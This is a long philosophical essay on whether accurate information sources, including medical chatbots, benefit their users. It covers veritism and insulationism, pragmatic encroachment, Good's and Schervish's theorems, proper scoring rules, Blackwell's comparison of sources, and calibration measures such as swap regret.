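Some epistemic goods don't fit this pattern. Open-mindedness still seems to be an intellectual virtue in someone surrounded by liars, even though stubbornness might leave them with fewer false beliefs. Goldman thinks a belief has a weak kind of justification if the person used an unreliable method but could not have known it was unreliable, even though such a method is not a good means to truth. Linda Zagzebski illustrates another difficulty, the swamping problem, with coffee. A good cup of coffee is no better for having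 come from a reliable machine. If reliable methods are good only because they tend to produce true beliefs, then a true belief is no better for having come from one, and it becomes hard to say why knowledge is better than a lucky guess.

Sylvan therefore gives veritists a second relation to use. He starts from G. E. Moore's remark that it is good to appreciate beautiful things. Appreciating a painting doesn't usually create more beauty, but it is good because beauty is good and appreciation is a fitting response to it. Thomas Hurka generalized this to the principle that if something is good for its own sake, fitting ways of valuing it are also good, whatever they lead to. Sylvan extends the principle to goods within a domain. If truth is good from the epistemic point of view, so is believing in a way that shows regard for the truth. This would explain what is good about the open-minded person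 among liars and the blameless user of a bad method, and why knowledge is better than a lucky guess.

In *Veritism and ways of deriving epistemic value*, Sjölin Wirling argues that insulationists cannot use this solution:

1. Valuing truth is good in Sylvan's way only if it is a fitting response to truth.
2. It is fitting to value something only if it is really good, because only then is there a reason to value it.
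3. If epistemic value is insulated, the epistemic value of truth doesn't imply that truth is really good.
4. So insulationists cannot infer from the epistemic value of truth that it is good to value truth.

She tests Sylvan's principle on torture, where the fundamental good is the victim's unbearable suffering. Judgments about means still make sense here, since practice makes a torturer more effective and is therefore good by the standards of torture. But the principle also implies that a torturer's delight in the victim's agony is good for its own sake by those standards, and it is hard to find any sense in which that is true. She suspects the example of beauty is convincing only because most readers already think beauty is really good.

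Gélineau makes a similar point with an imaginary Guild of Right Angle Appreciators. Its members agree that right angles are valuable from the guild's point of view, but disagree about whether to make as many as possible or to treat the existing ones with respect. Friendship doesn't call for having as many friends as possible, and we can see why by thinking about what makes friendship good. The guild's members have nothing similar to think about in the case of right angles, so they cannot settle their argument.

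Sylvan's best reply is that some domains contain values and others only rules. Nobody criticizes a speaker for failing to love the rules of grammar, but people do criticize someone who forms beliefs without caring whether they are true. Sjölin Wirling doubts this criticism shows that an attitude can be fitting merely within a domain. Members of some conservative Christian communities think it fitting to admire chastity, but they also think chastity is really good. People who criticize others for not caring about truth may likewise think truth is really good.

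She admits that this only shifts the burden of proof. The insulationist now has to find a domain whose members accept that its central good may be worthless but still think it fitting to love that good for its own sake. Sport might be such a domain, since supporters who say football is only a game can still despise a player who doesn't care about winning. She could reply that they admire achievement or loyalty, which may be good even if winning isn't.

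An insulationist could adopt a weaker position, on which truth has at least instrumental value but may not be good for its own sake. It would then be fitting to value truth as a means. Sjölin Wirling points out that this already assumes something about value simpliciter, so it gives up the neutrality insulation was supposed to provide. But it also means that a veritist can reject insulation and still think truth is good only for what it leads to. In that case, the value of an accurate source depends on what its users do with it, and anyone who takes the indirect route has to find out what that is.

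The second argument, in *No Virtuous Insulation*, concerns Pritchard's attempt to defend veritism by starting from people with intellectual virtues such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Sjölin Wirling reconstructs it like this:

1. The fundamental epistemic goods are the things that an intellectually virtuous inquirer cares about for their own sake.
2. An intellectually virtuous inquirer cares about truth for its own sake.
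3. So truth is a fundamental epistemic good.

Veritists have a second reason to want this approach, which is that it gives them a reply to the common objection that if truth is the fundamental good, people should collect as many truths as they can, however pointless. Pritchard can reply that virtuous inquirers don't do this, and that their example shows what it is to value truth properly.

Sjölin Wirling takes the first premise to mean that virtuous people are a guide to what is good, not that their approval makes things good. She argues that the premise fails on either reading of "intellectually virtuous". If it means having real virtues, the kind that make someone a better person, then virtuous people may show us what is really good. But insulation blocks the inference from real value to epistemic value just as it blocks the reverse. A hopeless research method might give a researcher great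 pleasure, and that pleasure would be good, but it wouldn't make the method epistemically better.

If "intellectually virtuous" only means excellent at inquiry, virtuous people may not care about truth for its own sake. Sjölin Wirling imagines an astrophysicist, Alison Zweistein, who does ground-breaking work, spends long hours in the lab and meets all the standards of her field, entirely because she has wanted a Nobel Prize since childhood. She is an excellent inquirer, but if we identified the fundamental epistemic good by what she values for its own sake, we would conclude that it was glory.

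Pritchard could say that Zweistein's motives prevent her from being intellectually virtuous. Sjölin Wirling suspects that people who react this way are thinking about what makes someone a good person, which returns them to the first meaning. Pritchard could instead keep insulation and argue for veritism from the aim of inquiry, or give up insulation and keep the argument from virtue. Giving up insulation might be easier for him because, as Sjölin Wirling notes, he already seems to treat intellectual virtues as real virtues in some of his writings.

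Both arguments are about which views veritists can combine. They don't show that insulation is false or that true belief is good. Sjölin Wirling says that someone who explains all derivative epistemic value in terms of means and ends could still accept insulation.

Michael Lynch argues, as Sjölin Wirling describes his view, that epistemic goods are necessary to a good life and valuable as part of it, not only as a means to it. Friendship is a plausible example. Gélineau observes that genuine friends need an accurate picture of each other. It would be odd to call two people close friends if they were wrong about almost everything in each other's character.

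An insulationist like Pritchard can agree with all of this, since truth would then be valuable because of its place in a good life and not because of its epistemic value. Also, even if a good life must include true beliefs, it doesn't follow that each true belief makes a life better, just as a good diet must include some fat but isn't improved by every extra spoonful.

### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

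Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something. The standard examples are the bank cases, which come from Keith DeRose and Jason Stanley. In the version in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* (Leary 2021), Hannah is driving home on a Friday with a paycheck to deposit and sees long lines at the bank. She remembers it being open on a Saturday before. It could have changed its hours, but she believes it will be open tomorrow and drives home. In one case nothing depends on the deposit, while in the other she will lose her home unless the money is in her account by Sunday.

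Encroachers argue that Hannah has the same evidence in both versions but knows the bank will be open in the first version and not in the second, so the stakes must make the difference. Fantl and McGrath (2012), in *Arguing for shifty epistemology*, distinguish between arguing from cases like this and arguing from principles. One popular principle is that people can act on what they know. Hannah can't reasonably act as if the bank will be open when she could lose her home, so by this principle she doesn't know that it will be.

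Suppose Hannah's credence that the bank will be open is 0.95 in both versions, and that waiting in line is as bad for her as losing $10. If finding the bank closed would cost her $20 in wasted time, driving home has an expected cost of 0.05 × $20 = $1, and she should drive home. If it would cost her $100,000, the expected cost is $5,000, and she should wait in line. Her credence is equally accurate in both versions, and if the bank opens, it adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 to her Brier score in each. Encroachment therefore makes no difference to accuracy scores, which measure her credence. Encroachers and their opponents disagree about whether a belief with that much support is good enough to be knowledge.

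In *Shifty Speech and Independent Thought* (2021), Mona Simion defends the view that knowledge is independent of practical considerations. New Books Network's summary describes the puzzle she addresses. The amount of evidence people need to know something doesn't seem to depend on its practical importance, and people shouldn't say they know something if they don't. Yet it seems they should have more evidence for a claim when more depends on it.

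Simion responds that an assertion can be proper by epistemic standards and still be the wrong thing to say, all things considered. With a home at stake, Hannah might be reckless to say that the bank will be open, even if she knows that it will. Simion also points out that a rule can mention knowledge without being an epistemic rule. An army might tell its gunners to fire only if they know that the enemy is in range, but nobody would try to learn what knowledge is by studying when gunners should fire.

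Encroachers can reply that people can tell these kinds of impropriety apart. "You shouldn't have said that" and "you don't know that" are different criticisms, and the second seems to apply to Hannah. Simion also lets some practical considerations back into her own account. She holds that someone who makes a moral claim should offer an explanation suited to the context, and which explanation is suitable depends partly on what people in that context need. She makes a better case that knowledge is independent of stakes than that everything epistemic is independent of practical interests.

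Leary's explanation of why the bank cases are persuasive relies on a distinction between reasons that bear on whether an attitude is correct and reasons that bear on whether it would be good to have. A boss's intelligence is the first kind of reason to admire them, because it helps make them admirable. The prospect of a promotion is the second kind. Leary argues that Hannah faces two risks. The risk that her belief is false is the same in both versions, and it is a reason of the first kind to doubt the belief. In the second version she also risks losing her home by acting on a false belief, and Leary thinks this gives her only a reason of the second kind.

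She supports this with examples about other attitudes. Adima has plenty of evidence that her boss, Bob, is admirable. If she admires him, she will stay late at work to impress him, which would put her in danger if he is secretly a sexual harasser, and there is a small chance that he is. The danger is a reason for Adima not to admire Bob, but it doesn't weaken her evidence about him. In another example, a biologist is unafraid of a bear because she is confident that it belongs to a harmless species, but there is a small chance that it belongs to one that attacks people who show no fear. In all these cases, harm will follow only if the person's attitude is incorrect and they act on it. Encroachers therefore have to explain why a risk that leaves admiration justified should make a belief unjustified.

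The best answer, which Leary discusses, is Fritz's argument that withholding belief means leaving a question open in later reasoning, and that high stakes bear directly on whether Hannah should leave this one open. Fritz adds that people can naturally withhold belief because a mistake would be disastrous, but find it much harder to withhold because someone has offered a bribe. Leary replies that thinking about the mortgage makes Hannah more sensitive to the chance that the bank has changed its hours, which was a reason for doubt all along. This reply explains why withholding comes naturally, but it answers less well Fritz's claim that withholding serves to keep a question open, since Adima doesn't close any question by admiring Bob. Leary has given encroachers something difficult to explain but hasn't refuted them.

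She also thinks rejecting encroachment is compatible with pragmatism, the view that practical benefits and harms are real reasons for and against believing something. A pragmatist can say that Hannah is epistemically justified in believing the bank will be open but that, all things considered, she should withhold belief.

Gélineau identifies a way Perrine's position could lead to something like encroachment. If true beliefs have real value, some more than others, and a belief is justified if people formed it in a way that promotes this value, then we would expect the standard of justification to vary with the importance of the subject. A belief about a loved one might need more or less support than a belief about an entry in an old phone book. Most epistemologists who explain justification in terms of truth don't accept this, which Gélineau takes as a sign that they don't have real value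 in mind.

If encroachment is true, the stakes affect whether a belief counts as knowledge. That wouldn't support the value premise, because it doesn't follow that knowledge is good simpliciter, but it would make a test score less informative about what users know. Two people could read the same correct answer from Alder and have the same reasons to trust it. The one who was idly curious about headaches might come to know the answer while the one deciding whether to go to hospital did not.

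### If the critics are right

If Perrine is right that every epistemically good belief is, to that extent, really good, then the value premise is true. The balance premise, that no other effect of the source outweighs the gain, still needs support. In Perrine's view, epistemic value is one kind of final value among several, and something good in one way can be bad overall. If a patient learns the correct name of their condition from Alder but stays at home when they should have gone to hospital, the true belief is worth something, but the patient would have been better off with Birch. Perrine's view allows us to weigh the belief against the harm, as Goldman wanted to, but doesn't imply that the belief weighs more.

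The value would also lie in users' beliefs rather than the source's score. Alder's 95 correct answers were about written cases, and Alder could get that score without any patient believing them. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots did much better alone than people did when using them, and on Perrine's view any value would lie in what those people came to believe. A user who already believed the right answer, or would have found it with a search engine, would still gain no true belief from the chatbot.

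Finally, nobody has said how much a true belief is worth. Suppose that for every 100 users, Alder leaves 10 more than Birch does with a true belief about what is wrong with them, while Birch gets 20 more to the right care. If these were the only differences, Alder would be better overall only if each true belief was worth more than two people getting the right care. Almost nobody would accept that, so a rough idea of the value is enough to judge this case. When the practical effects are small, we need a more precise one. If one history chatbot gives people more true beliefs about the Hanseatic League and another saves them ten minutes, we can't tell which benefits them more without knowing what the beliefs are worth. The simpliciter conception implies that they are worth something, but not how much.

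So even if Perrine is right, an accurate source may not benefit its users overall. It still could if Sosa is right, because insulation is compatible with true beliefs being very valuable, either for their own sake or for their effects.

The dispute still affects what researchers should count when they compare sources. Suppose two chatbots lead people to the same decisions, take the same time and leave them equally reassured, but only the first chatbot's users understand their condition correctly. If Perrine is right, the first chatbot is better, and a trial that records only decisions and health will miss part of the benefit. If insulation is correct, researchers need another reason to count the difference, such as Lynch's view of a good life or evidence that people who understand their condition take better care of themselves in later years.

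## When greater accuracy leads to better decisions

The indirect argument that accuracy benefits users depends first on the decision premise, that better scores lead to better decisions. The mathematical case for this premise is strong, at least for users who reason perfectly.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, begins with a person called Alice who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her utilities are:

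| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 0 |

If Alice's credence in rain is x, the expected utility of taking the umbrella is −x − 2(1 − x) = x − 2. The expected utility of leaving it is −4x. Taking it is better when x − 2 > −4x, which simplifies to x > 2/5, so her decision threshold is 2/5.

The threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Going without the umbrella leaves Alice 3 units worse off if it rains, and carrying it leaves her 2 units worse off if it stays dry, so her threshold is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. If someone with chest pain thinks ignoring a heart attack would be 99 times as bad as a wasted trip to hospital, their threshold is 1%.

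If it is going to rain, a higher credence in rain never makes Alice's decision worse. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 leads her to take the umbrella, and raising it further to 0.9 doesn't change her decision. The same is true of lower credences if it is going to stay dry. So for any one decision of this kind, the more accurate of two credences leads to a choice at least as good as the other would.

### Good's theorem

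A source that is usually right can still mislead someone on a particular day. Suppose Alice plans to take her umbrella, but leaves it at home after reading a forecast of sunshine and gets soaked. She would have been better off not reading the forecast. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent should accept this risk when information is free, because the expected utility of getting the information before deciding is never lower than that of deciding without it.

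*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse could work out its chance of winning from the jockey's name alone or from everything they know. Both answers may be correct relative to the evidence used, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good answered that people who use more evidence can expect to choose better bets. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

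The proof compares two quantities. Let the available acts be A_1, A_2 and so on, and let E_1, E_2 and so on be the possible answers from the source. Then:

- value of deciding now = the maximum over acts of Σ P(E_k) × EU(A_j given E_k)
- value of asking first = Σ P(E_k) × the maximum over acts of EU(A_j given E_k)

Someone who decides without asking the source has to choose one act and take its average result over all the answers the source might have given. If they ask first, they can choose the best act for each answer. They can't expect to do worse by asking, because they could still choose the same act whatever the answer. The mathematical point, as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two are equal only if some act is best whatever the answer is.

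Suppose Alice's credence in rain is 0.3. Without a forecast, she leaves her umbrella at home, and her expected utility is −1.2. Now suppose she can read a free forecast. It is "wet" on a quarter of days, and it rains on 90% of those days. It is "dry" on the other days, and it rains on 10% of them. After a "wet" forecast she takes the umbrella, and her expected utility is −1.1. After a "dry" forecast she leaves it, and her expected utility is −0.4. Before she reads the forecast, her expected utility is 0.25 × (−1.1) + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.575, much better than −1.2, even though she will sometimes get wet after a "dry" forecast.

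Good assumed that people become certain of what they learn, which is unrealistic when their source could be wrong. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) proves the same result for people who revise their credences in response to uncertain information.

The theorem has exceptions. In one of Schwarz's examples, you would choose a crime novel over a biography for its suspense. If you first read a summary that names the villain, the novel is spoiled and you choose the biography instead. In another, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would choose if you had no evidence about either, and nothing in the other. Someone who has seen inside offers you a note naming the box with the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is correct. You can expect to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but if you read it, you will follow it,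 and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents.

Information makes people worse off in these examples because reading it changes the value of an act or interferes with a prediction about what they will do. Such cases do occur, but they are fairly unusual and unlikely to affect someone checking whether it will rain. A more important limitation is that Good's theorem compares having a source with having none. Choosing between two sources requires a way to measure how much each is worth.

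### Schervish's theorem

Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) supplied the mathematics for this, and Levinstein uses it to explain what accuracy scores measure. The first step is to put every decision on a common scale. Alice loses 3 by leaving the umbrella on a wet day and 2 by taking it on a dry day. Dividing each loss by their sum gives 3/5 and 2/5. In general, a user with threshold q loses 1 − q by failing to act when the event happens and q by acting when it doesn't, and we can multiply both losses by a number that represents the stakes.

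If whether to take an umbrella were the only decision that depended on the weather, we could score Alice's credence by her loss from that decision. This would be a proper scoring rule, since she would expect to do best by using her actual credence. But it would be crude, because credences of 0.41 and 0.99 would always get the same score.

People usually form credences before they know what they will use them for. The same forecast might help Alice decide about an umbrella, a picnic and a bet. Let m(q) be the weight of decisions with threshold q, which is how likely she is to face one multiplied by how much is at stake on average when she does. The expected loss from a credence of x is then:

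- if the event happens: g₁(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq
- if it does not happen: g₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

The first integral covers thresholds above x, where Alice doesn't act but should have. The second covers thresholds below x, where she acts but shouldn't have. By Schervish's theorem, g₁ and g₀ together always make a proper scoring rule. If m(q) is positive almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper, which means her actual credence is the only one she expects to get the best score. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from some choice of m(q).

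To see why the rule is proper, suppose Alice's credence is 0.6 and she considers acting as if it were 0.8. This would change her decisions only where the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.8. In those cases she would act even though she thinks the event isn't likely enough to justify it. She therefore expects the change to leave her worse off, or to make no difference if she never faces such a decision.

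The simplest choice is to set m(q) to 1 everywhere. The integrals are then (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, which are half the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice a user's average loss when all thresholds have equal weight. Other weights give the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the credence given to what happened, and the spherical score, which uses the angle between the forecast and the truth.

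| Score | Weight m(q) | Thresholds with most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | constant | all equal |
| Log | 1/(q(1 − q)) | close to 0 and 1 |
| Spherical | 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2) | close to 0.5 |

The log score gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5, while the spherical score gives 0.5 nearly three times as much weight as 0.01.

Levinstein thinks the best score depends on the question. A homeowner would pay much more for insurance if the chance of a fire this year was 1 in 100 than if it was 1 in 10,000, so small differences near zero matter, and something like the log score is appropriate. It isn't a perfect fit, because the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't change what the homeowner does. Most everyday decisions about rain have thresholds somewhere in the middle, so the spherical score is a better approximation for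 them.

Choosing a score therefore means making an assumption about users' decisions, even unintentionally. The choice can change which source of information ranks higher. In Levinstein's example, Alice's credence that her baseball team won last night is 0.5. She could look up who pitched, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she could use a method that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise gives her no information. Looking up the pitcher gives the better expected Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.2, where lower is better. The other method gives the better expected log score, about 0.55 against 0.56, because the log score gives so much weight to decisions that require near certainty.

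### When the source with the better score is worse

The same thing can happen to users who make only one kind of decision. Suppose there is frost on half of all nights, and two sources forecast it. Source A gives a probability of 0.3 on half of the nights and 0.7 on the other half. Source B gives 0 on a tenth of the nights and 5/9 on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. B's is 0.9 × (5/9) × (4/9), or about 0.222, so A has the better score.

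One gardener grows cabbages and thinks that covering them for nothing is as bad as leaving them out in a frost. This gardener's threshold is 0.5. Another grows seedlings and thinks that a frost on uncovered plants is four times as bad as covering them for nothing, which gives a threshold of 0.2. Their expected losses per night, on the scale above, are:

| Gardener | With A | With B | With no source |
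|---|---|---|---|
| Cabbages (threshold 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Seedlings (threshold 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With A, the cabbage grower covers the plants when the forecast is 0.7 and leaves them uncovered when it is 0.3. Either way there is a 30% chance of a mistake, and each mistake means a loss of 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.15. With B, the grower covers the plants on nine nights out of ten and is wrong on four-ninths of those nights, so the expected loss is 0.9 × (4/9) × 0.5 = 0.20.

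The seedling grower covers the plants unless the chance of frost is below 20%. A's forecasts never go that low, so the grower covers them every night and loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the same as without A. B forecasts a 0% chance on one night in ten, when the grower can safely leave the plants uncovered. This reduces the loss to 0.9 × (4/9) × 0.2 = 0.08.

A is better at making distinctions around the middle of the scale, while B can occasionally rule frost out. B is therefore better for every threshold between 0 and 0.375, and A is better from there to 0.7. Above 0.7, neither source would ever lead anyone to act. The Brier score favours A because it averages over all thresholds, and A's advantage at middle thresholds outweighs B's advantage at low ones. But if the stakes are the same for every gardener and there are more than five seedling growers for every two cabbage growers, B is better for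 the group as a whole.

People deciding whether a symptom needs urgent attention often seek care even when the risk is low, because a missed emergency is so much worse than a wasted trip. A source that separates a 30% risk from a 70% risk may help them little, since they would probably seek care at either level. They may gain much more from a source that can sometimes rule out an emergency, even if it has a worse Brier score.

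One source can be at least as good as another for every ideal user, whatever their decision or threshold. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when the second source's reports could be produced by adding random noise to the first's. The noise can depend on the first source's report but must not contain any further information about the event. For calibrated forecasts of a single yes-or-no event, this condition holds exactly when the first source's expected loss is no higher than the second's at every threshold, and so exactly when the first does at least as well on every proper scoring rule.

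Neither A nor B meets Blackwell's condition. Mixing nights when A forecasts 0.3 with nights when it forecasts 0.7 never produces a group of nights without frost, so adding noise to A's forecasts can't reproduce B's. Mixing B's forecasts never produces a group with frost on more than 5/9 of the nights, so adding noise to B's forecasts can't reproduce A's forecasts of 0.7.

Levinstein describes a pair of advisers who do meet it. Carol's credence that the team won is always 0.8 or 0.2, and Bob's is always 0.6 or 0.4. Alice trusts both of them to be calibrated. We could make Carol's forecasts like Bob's by rolling a die after each one and switching high to low, or low to high, on a five or a six. The team would then have won after 60% of the high forecasts, because (2/3) × 0.8 + (1/3) × 0.2 = 0.6. So Alice should prefer Carol's advice however she plans to use it. Similarly, a well-run poll of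 5,000 voters is at least as useful as one of 50, since anyone who had the larger poll could throw most of it away.

Greater accuracy most reliably leads to better decisions when one source is better than another in Blackwell's sense. Whatever their aims, rational users who understand the better source can then expect to decide at least as well with it as with the other. When neither source is better in this sense, a higher score shows that one is better on average over a particular mix of decisions, and some users may still be better off with the other.

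### What the practical argument assumes

Levinstein's results are about an ideal user, Alice, whose credences obey the laws of probability and who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Real people often don't meet these conditions, so experiments on how they use advice matter a great deal to whether greater accuracy leads to better decisions.

Her acts also can't affect the event. Taking an umbrella doesn't make rain less likely, but a student who reads that they will probably pass an exam may stop revising and fail. Levinstein contrasts your credence that you will get a promotion with your credence that you will get it if you bribe your boss. The two may have quite different practical value.

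Her credences also must not affect the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme case in which a mind reader controls whether a proposition is true. The mind reader makes it false if your credence in it is above 0.5, and true otherwise. The exception is for people with one particular incoherent set of credences, whom the mind reader rewards by making them right. In this case, someone who wants to be accurate seems to have a reason to be incoherent. A more ordinary example is a nervous speaker whose confidence makes the speech go well.

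Finally, Levinstein assumes that beliefs do not directly benefit or harm the person who holds them. This excludes, for example, the comfort of thinking that your colleagues like you. He makes this assumption and the previous one for simplicity, and both are reasonable for most questions about rain or frost.

Even when all the assumptions are true, the value to Alice of consulting a source depends on the credences she ends up with, rather than directly on the source's accuracy. Suppose Bob is always certain of the wrong answer, and Alice knows it. His accuracy could not be worse, but she will be perfectly accurate after talking to him, because she will believe the opposite of what he says. If she instead rightly takes a source's credences at face value, hers will match them, which is one reason calibration matters.

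### What justifies proper scoring rules?

Levinstein thinks accuracy is worth measuring because accurate credences help people get what they want. Accuracy-first epistemologists, including James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, are veritists. They want to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy without appealing to its practical benefits. Joyce argues, for example, that if your credences break the laws of probability, some other set of credences would be more accurate however the world turned out.

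His argument requires strictly proper scores, which excludes some natural measures of accuracy, such as the total distance between your credences and the truth. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn that contains one red, one green and one blue ball. If your credence in each colour is 1/3, your total distance from the truth will be 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. If your credence in each is 0, the total will be only 1. So this measure favours someone who is certain that the ball won't be any of the three colours. Everyone in the debate wants to avoid that result, but they disagree about whether the value of accuracy is enough to rule it out.

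In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard compare scores for credences with ways of marking exams. Some teachers give no marks for a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Others subtract marks, which might train doctors better. Both methods reward accuracy, but they also reward different attitudes to risk. They think scores for credences could differ in the same way. The Brier score squares the distance between credence and truth, but one could instead raise it to the power 3/2 or 3. With either alternative, the score still improves as a credence gets closer to the truth, and someone who is certain of every truth still gets the best score.

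Neither measure is proper. If the known chance of an event is 0.7, a person should report about 0.84 when scored with the power 3/2 and about 0.60 when scored with the power 3. Joyce would reject both measures because rational people should be immodest, meaning that they should not expect other credences to be more accurate than their own. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) explains immodesty with an analogy from David Lewis. A consumer magazine would be incoherent if it recommended one toaster and also told readers to trust a rival magazine that recommended a different one.

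Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that this argument relies on the value of coherence or self-trust. If accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic good, coherence and self-trust can matter only as means to accuracy, and Joyce doesn't show that they are. They make a similar reply to Pettigrew, who appeals to the value of calibration. Suppose that one of two toadstools is edible. Bonnie's credence that it is edible is 0.5 for each toadstool. Clyde's is 0.9 for the edible one and 0.2 for the other. Bonnie is calibrated and Clyde isn't, but his credences are closer to the truth. In their view, someone who favors Bonnie for her calibration must value something besides accuracy.

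This seems right as a criticism of the purely epistemic arguments they discuss. But the practical argument gives a good reason not to use their alternatives when choosing a source for other people. A chatbot trained to do well on the power 3/2 score would learn to output 0.84 when the chance was 0.7. A user who trusted that number and had a threshold of 0.8 would act, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the chatbot had output 0.7, the user would not have acted, and the expected loss would have been 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. An ideal user would not benefit from this kind of exaggeration, whatever decisions they faced.

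Allan Gibbard had already argued that concern for truth alone doesn't require proper scores, and that the reason for them is that we use credences to guide action. Horowitz reports that Gibbard takes immodesty to be a sign of "guidance value" rather than accuracy. On his account, it makes sense for rational people to be satisfied with their own credences because they expect those credences to guide them best. Levinstein's position is similar. He still calls accuracy the only epistemic good, but he disagrees with accuracy-first epistemologists about where its value comes from.

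Horowitz defends a purely epistemic notion of accuracy without starting from scores. She holds that credences are accurate to the extent that they support true guesses between two propositions. If it is raining, people with credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in rain will both guess "rain" over "no rain". They may differ if they have to choose between rain and heads on a coin that they know lands heads 70% of the time. This choice works much like a decision with a threshold of 0.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gabrielle Kerbel has shown that averaging the quality of such guesses over a large range of choices produces a strictly proper score. So averaging over choices may justify proper scores even if nothing practical depends on the choices. But someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each choice, and it is hard to see how the value of truth could settle that.

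Another objection is that purely epistemic value may not be measurable in numbers. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, point out that economists can work out how much more someone likes oranges than apples by offering lotteries with different chances of each. This method relies on the person's preferences. Accuracy-first epistemologists say that epistemic value doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so they need a different method. Levinstein avoids this problem because the losses in his integrals come from what users want, but as a result he has no single score that is right for everyone.

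Some accuracy-first epistemologists claim to have found a single correct measure of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two characterizations of accuracy that single out the Brier score. Even if one of them is correct, the seedling grower would still be better off with B, which is less accurate than A by that score.

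Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also object to Levinstein's own argument. Schervish's theorem guarantees a strictly proper score only if m(q) is positive almost everywhere, but some truths are useless. If someone has ten seconds to live and doesn't care about trees, whether Muir Woods has an even number of giant sequoias makes no difference to anything this person will do. Levinstein could answer that people should never be completely certain that a truth is useless, because even a remote chance of needing it is enough. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think they can be certain in a case like this, and they seem to be right.

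But if none of a person's decisions depend on the answer, both integrals are zero and every credence gets the same score, because there is no practical loss to measure. This doesn't support the alternatives with powers of 3/2 and 3. It is the right result for judging whether a source is useful, since even perfect accuracy about the sequoias would not improve that person's decisions.

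## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves open

People who treat a calibrated source's probabilities as correct will, on average, get the results they expect from their decisions. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a theorem about what these users gain.

### No swap regret

Suppose a commuter reads a forecast each morning, trusts it, and chooses between an umbrella, a raincoat and neither. At the end of the year he considers rules such as "whenever I took the umbrella, I should have worn the raincoat". His swap regret is the amount per day he would have gained by following the best such rule, or zero if none would have helped. Foster and Vohra proved that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no user who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever that user's options and aims.

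To see why calibration rules out swap regret, suppose the umbrella is the commuter's best choice whenever the chance of rain is between 40% and 70%. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on half the days with a 50% forecast, so the umbrella is the best choice for those days as a group. The same is true for every other forecast in that range. Since swapping the umbrella for something else wouldn't help him in any of these groups, it wouldn't help him across all of them.

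Now suppose it rains on only 50% of the days with a forecast of 60%. Some user must then have swap regret. One example is a consultant who copies the forecast when giving clients a probability of rain and is paid according to the Brier score. Replacing every "60%" with "50%" would improve the consultant's average score on those days by 0.1², or 0.01.

The rules include taking the same action every day, so a user with no swap regret does at least as well as they would have by ignoring the forecasts and always taking whichever single action was best overall.

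### What miscalibration costs

Real sources are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much their users lose as a result. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) propose measuring this with calibration decision loss. For a given decision, they compare what a user gets by trusting the forecasts with what the user would get by acting instead on how often the event actually followed each forecast. The calibration decision loss is the largest such difference across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They limit the payoffs because doubling a user's stakes would double the loss.

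In the main example, a source forecasts 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The event occurs after 20% of the 0.4 forecasts and 80% of the 0.6 forecasts, so the ECE is 0.2. But a user with a decision threshold of 0.5 loses nothing from this miscalibration, because they act on 0.6 and not on 0.4, and would make the same choices if the forecasts were corrected to 0.2 and 0.8.

Miscalibration does hurt a user with a threshold of 0.7. As before, this user loses 0.3 by failing to act when the event happens and 0.7 by acting when it doesn't. Both forecasts are below 0.7, so the user never acts. The event happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With corrected forecasts, the user would act on 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and not on 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. These average 0.10, so miscalibration raises this user's expected loss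 by 0.05.

Strictly speaking, the user with a threshold of 0.7 has no swap regret, because they never act and always acting would be worse. They could do better only by acting on one forecast and not the other, but swap regret counts only gains from replacing an action every time it was taken. Calibration decision loss includes this gain, so for a single decision it can be greater than swap regret.

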